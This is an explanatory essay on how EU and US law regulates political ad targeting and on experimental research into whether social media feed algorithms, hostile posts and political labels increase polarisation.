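The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label that names the sponsor and the election or law it concerns, and states whether the ad was targeted. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads. Profiling based on political opinions is illegal even with consent. Parties can still write to their members and newsletter subscribers.

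In 2023 the European Commission, which proposed this regulation, promoted a bill against child abuse material with ads on X and used keywords about parties and politicians to exclude some users from the audience. The EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded it in December 2024 for breaking existing rules on processing people's political opinions.

Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply with the new regulation. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both complained that the law was too complicated or uncertain. This ended paid political microtargeting on the two largest advertising platforms there, along with ordinary, properly labelled political ads. Losing those ads may hurt a new party or a small charity more than an established party with a large following. The platforms still carry unpaid political posts and decide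 who sees them.

American law puts no general limit on using inferred politics to target ads. The Federal Election Commission requires many online campaign ads to carry a notice of who paid for them, but groups can often avoid this requirement by attacking a candidate without telling people how to vote. The sponsors of the suppression ads that Kim and colleagues found had not reported their campaigns to the authorities.

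Most of the limits on political ad targeting come from the platforms. Since 2020 Google has let American election advertisers target ads only by age, gender, location and the subject of the page where the ad appears. Facebook removed political beliefs from its targeting categories in 2022, but advertisers can still upload a list of people, so a campaign can infer party labels elsewhere and use them on Facebook.

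Neither the American nor the European rules fit chatbots well. In the EU, a chatbot that a party pays for would probably count as political advertising, but a general assistant that guesses its user's politics and adjusts its answers probably wouldn't, because no sponsor has paid for the message.

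## Whether sorting people by politics drives them apart

Campaigns set out to influence people, but a social media company could drive its users apart without meaning to, just by showing each of them what they are likely to click on. The usual word for the result is polarisation, which covers at least three different things. Two neighbours, a Republican and a Democrat, could grow apart in any of these ways:

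- They disagree more and more about taxes and immigration (*issue polarisation*).
- They come to dislike and distrust each other's party (*affective polarisation*). Researchers often measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.
- They follow different people and read different news, so that neither sees what the other sees (*audience segregation*).

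Reading different news, disagreeing, and detesting the other party can each happen without the others. People who read different newspapers may still agree about most things, and people who detest each other's party may want the same tax rate.

The *echo chamber* hypothesis holds that people who hear only their own side become more extreme or more hostile. Many researchers who build classifiers for news articles hope to prevent this. Feng and colleagues write in the introduction to KGAP that detecting political perspectives would help alleviate echo chambers, and Ko and colleagues give much the same reason for building KHAN. But a program that can tell left-wing articles from right-wing ones could just as easily supply readers with only articles they agree with. Neither paper tests how using the labels affects readers.

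### How a feed might push people apart

The supposed path from sorting to polarisation has four steps:

1. The platform learns which way a user leans, either by assigning a political label or just by recording clicks.
2. It ranks posts that the user will agree with, or be angry about, above other posts.
3. The user sees less of the other side, or more hostility towards it.
4. The user's opinions or feelings change.

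Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe the usual account of how sorting drives people apart as a loop. Users engage with posts they agree with, and the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and shows them more of the same. None of these steps requires a political label.

In an invented example, a user clicks on 6% of left-wing posts and 4% of right-wing ones. Her feed starts with 50 of each, so she clicks on three left-wing posts and two right-wing ones. If the platform gives each kind of post a share of next week's feed equal to its share of this week's clicks, the left-wing share rises to 60% after one week, 69% after two, 77% after three and 84% after four. The platform could do this without labelling any posts as left-wing, by grouping them according to who else clicked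 on them.

A platform can also promote enraging posts using engagement data alone, if those posts get clicks. Piccardi and colleagues found only partial support for this on X. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

Remedies are more likely to need a political label. A platform can't deliberately show people opposing views without estimating their own. Researchers need the same estimate to find out whether echo chambers exist. A ban on inferring users' politics would therefore leave the feedback loop between clicks and recommendations in place and make it harder to measure.

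### How separate people's feeds are

Facebook has an internal classifier that scores American users from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used it in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* to study what adult US users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of the content they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from those on the other side. The rest came from sources in between. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Politics and news each made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

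These feeds are lopsided, but most are far from the 84% that the invented loop reaches in a month. The classifier's mistakes may hide some of the separation, since a mislabelled user's like-minded posts would count as coming from the other side. But if the classifier relies on who a user's friends are, it could also make feeds look more uniform than they are.

Audiences for political news are more clearly divided. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises a study of 208 million Facebook users that measured segregation as follows:

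segregation = conservative share of the audience for news that conservatives saw − conservative share of the audience for news that liberals saw

If those shares were 70% and 35%, segregation would be 0.35, which is about the level the study found. Segregation was lowest for the news people could have seen, higher for what the feed showed them, and highest for what they clicked on or shared. Both the algorithm and users' choices therefore seem to increase it. Pages and groups, which people choose to join, were more segregated than posts from friends.

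### Taking the sorting away

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether showing people fewer like-minded posts reduces polarisation, in a three-month experiment with 23,377 consenting users around the 2020 presidential election. For a random half of them, Facebook ranked content from like-minded sources lower in the feed, which cut that content's share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources in between filled more of the freed space. Users in this group also became more likely to click on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

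The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the same election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They replaced the usual ranked feed for some of these users with a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first. On Facebook, like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the usual one, and the share from sources on the other side also fell slightly. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, but neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed significantly. According to Iyer, a third experiment,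 which removed reshared posts, had no significant effect on polarisation either.

These results are strong evidence that a few months of a better-mixed feed will not calm people down, but weaker evidence that sorting never did any harm. Many participants had used Facebook for years, and a change made in the middle of an election may have come too late to undo what they had already absorbed. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* adds that stable attitudes, as measured by surveys, rarely shift in response to short-term product changes. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts rather than increasing them, and they point out that an increase might have had a larger effect.

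Meta took part in the research but could not block publication. The project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Switching an algorithm on

In 2023 users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could have people who had been avoiding the algorithm switch it on. Working without X's cooperation, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

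Among the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on current issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off for people who had started with it had no comparable effect.

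Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It promoted conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect from switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but not for personality.

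Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds on X and 5.4% in their chronological ones, so the algorithm didn't work quite like an echo chamber. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation. It may still have widened the gap on issues, because the shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents while Democrats barely moved. The sample was too small to be sure of that difference. The experiment also can't show whether the algorithm favoured conservative posts because they attracted more engagement or for some other reason.

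### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw, whichever side it came from. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. An LLM checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

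After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added hostile posts that matched their own politics for others. A week later, compared with their control groups, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants noticed no change in their feed.

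The study, published in *Science* in November 2025, is the clearest evidence that a feed can make people dislike the other party. But its estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), and the effect may have been brief, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended.

Hostility may therefore matter more than agreement. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, which might be why participants' feelings did not change. But the chronological Facebook feed cut uncivil content by almost half and had no effect on feelings either, which counts against this explanation. This may be because Facebook's measure covers all rude language, much of which has nothing to do with politics.

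In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared five alternative ranking methods with the platforms' own among 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Taken together, the five methods shrank the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Participants felt warmer towards the other side but cooler towards their own. The methods had no significant effect on empathy with the other side or on support for partisan violence.

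Two of the methods had significant effects individually. One ranked constructive posts higher and insulting or outraged ones lower, without using anyone's political views. The other added stories from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political leanings. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, although they spent a little more time on X.

An effect of 1.5 degrees is small, though Stray and colleagues compare it with two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. They argue that it could grow if a platform changed the feed for everyone, since people who post would have less reason to be nasty. That argument is plausible but untested. Their last survey received only 3,739 responses.

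### Showing people the other side

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues tested whether showing people opposing views counters the effect of echo chambers. They paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following a Twitter bot that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily have been due to chance.

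Ro'ee Levy got a better result with news in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), when he offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets. News from the other side reduced affective polarisation by about one degree and had no detectable effect on political opinions. Levy also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they subscribed. This last finding supports the second step of the supposed path.

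Piccardi and colleagues cite Bail's and Levy's results as conflicting, but Bail measured opinions on issues, whereas Levy found an improvement in feelings about the parties. The source may also matter, since a Republican might find two dozen posts a day from Democratic politicians and their allies much more irritating than a newspaper he chose to follow.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the parties |
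|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Posts from the other side | Republicans moved right | – |
| Levy | News from the other side | No effect found | Gap about 1 degree smaller |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts | No effect found | No effect found |
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | No effect found | No effect found |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | Moved right | No effect found |
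| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | – | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new ranking methods | – | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

A dash marks an outcome that wasn't a focus of the experiment. None of these changes affected both opinions and feelings. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures warmth towards the opposing party and the other measures the gap between the two parties.

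More elaborate ways of mixing a feed have not clearly worked better. One of Stray and colleagues' methods replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another selected posts that break stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. Both methods were estimated to reduce polarisation, but neither effect was statistically significant, and the stereotype-breaking posts made people's experience of social media worse.

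### When people can see the labels

AllSides and Ground News show readers political labels to encourage balanced reading, but a reader can also use the labels to avoid the other side. Mingkun Gao and colleagues found signs of this in *To Label or Not to Label* (2018), an experiment in which some people saw labels giving each article's political stance. The labels seemed to strengthen people's preference for articles they agreed with, and they could make fake news look more trustworthy.

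In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022), Timo Spinde and colleagues gave 985 people a biased liberal or conservative article. Warning readers about media bias or highlighting the biased phrases made them more aware of the article's slant, but labeling its political position did not. None of the three changed readers' attitudes to the topic.

Showing people how their own reading leans may work better than labelling articles. Sean Munson and colleagues built a browser tool that classified the sites people visited and showed each person, and no one else, how far their news reading leaned to one side. They reported in 2013 that it led to a modest move towards balance.

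Labels on people are riskier. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to choose which of two high school students should get a scholarship. When the students' records revealed their party, about 80% of partisans chose the student from their own party, and many did so even when the other student had better grades. The label gave people an opportunity to act on a dislike they already had.

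Political labels can also make people learn less from each other. In a 2018 experiment by Douglas Guilbeault, Joshua Becker and Damon Centola, 2,400 liberals and conservatives interpreted a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. In mixed groups with no sign of anyone's politics, both sides became more accurate and the difference between them disappeared. Groups learned less when members could see each other's political identities, or even just the two parties' logos on the screen.

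These experiments were short, and they measured choices and estimates rather than lasting hostility. Nobody appears to have put party labels on ordinary users of a large platform and tracked their feelings about each other for months. If a platform inferred the labels instead of asking users, some would be wrong, and people might dismiss a neighbour's view of a school budget because the platform had assigned her to the wrong party.
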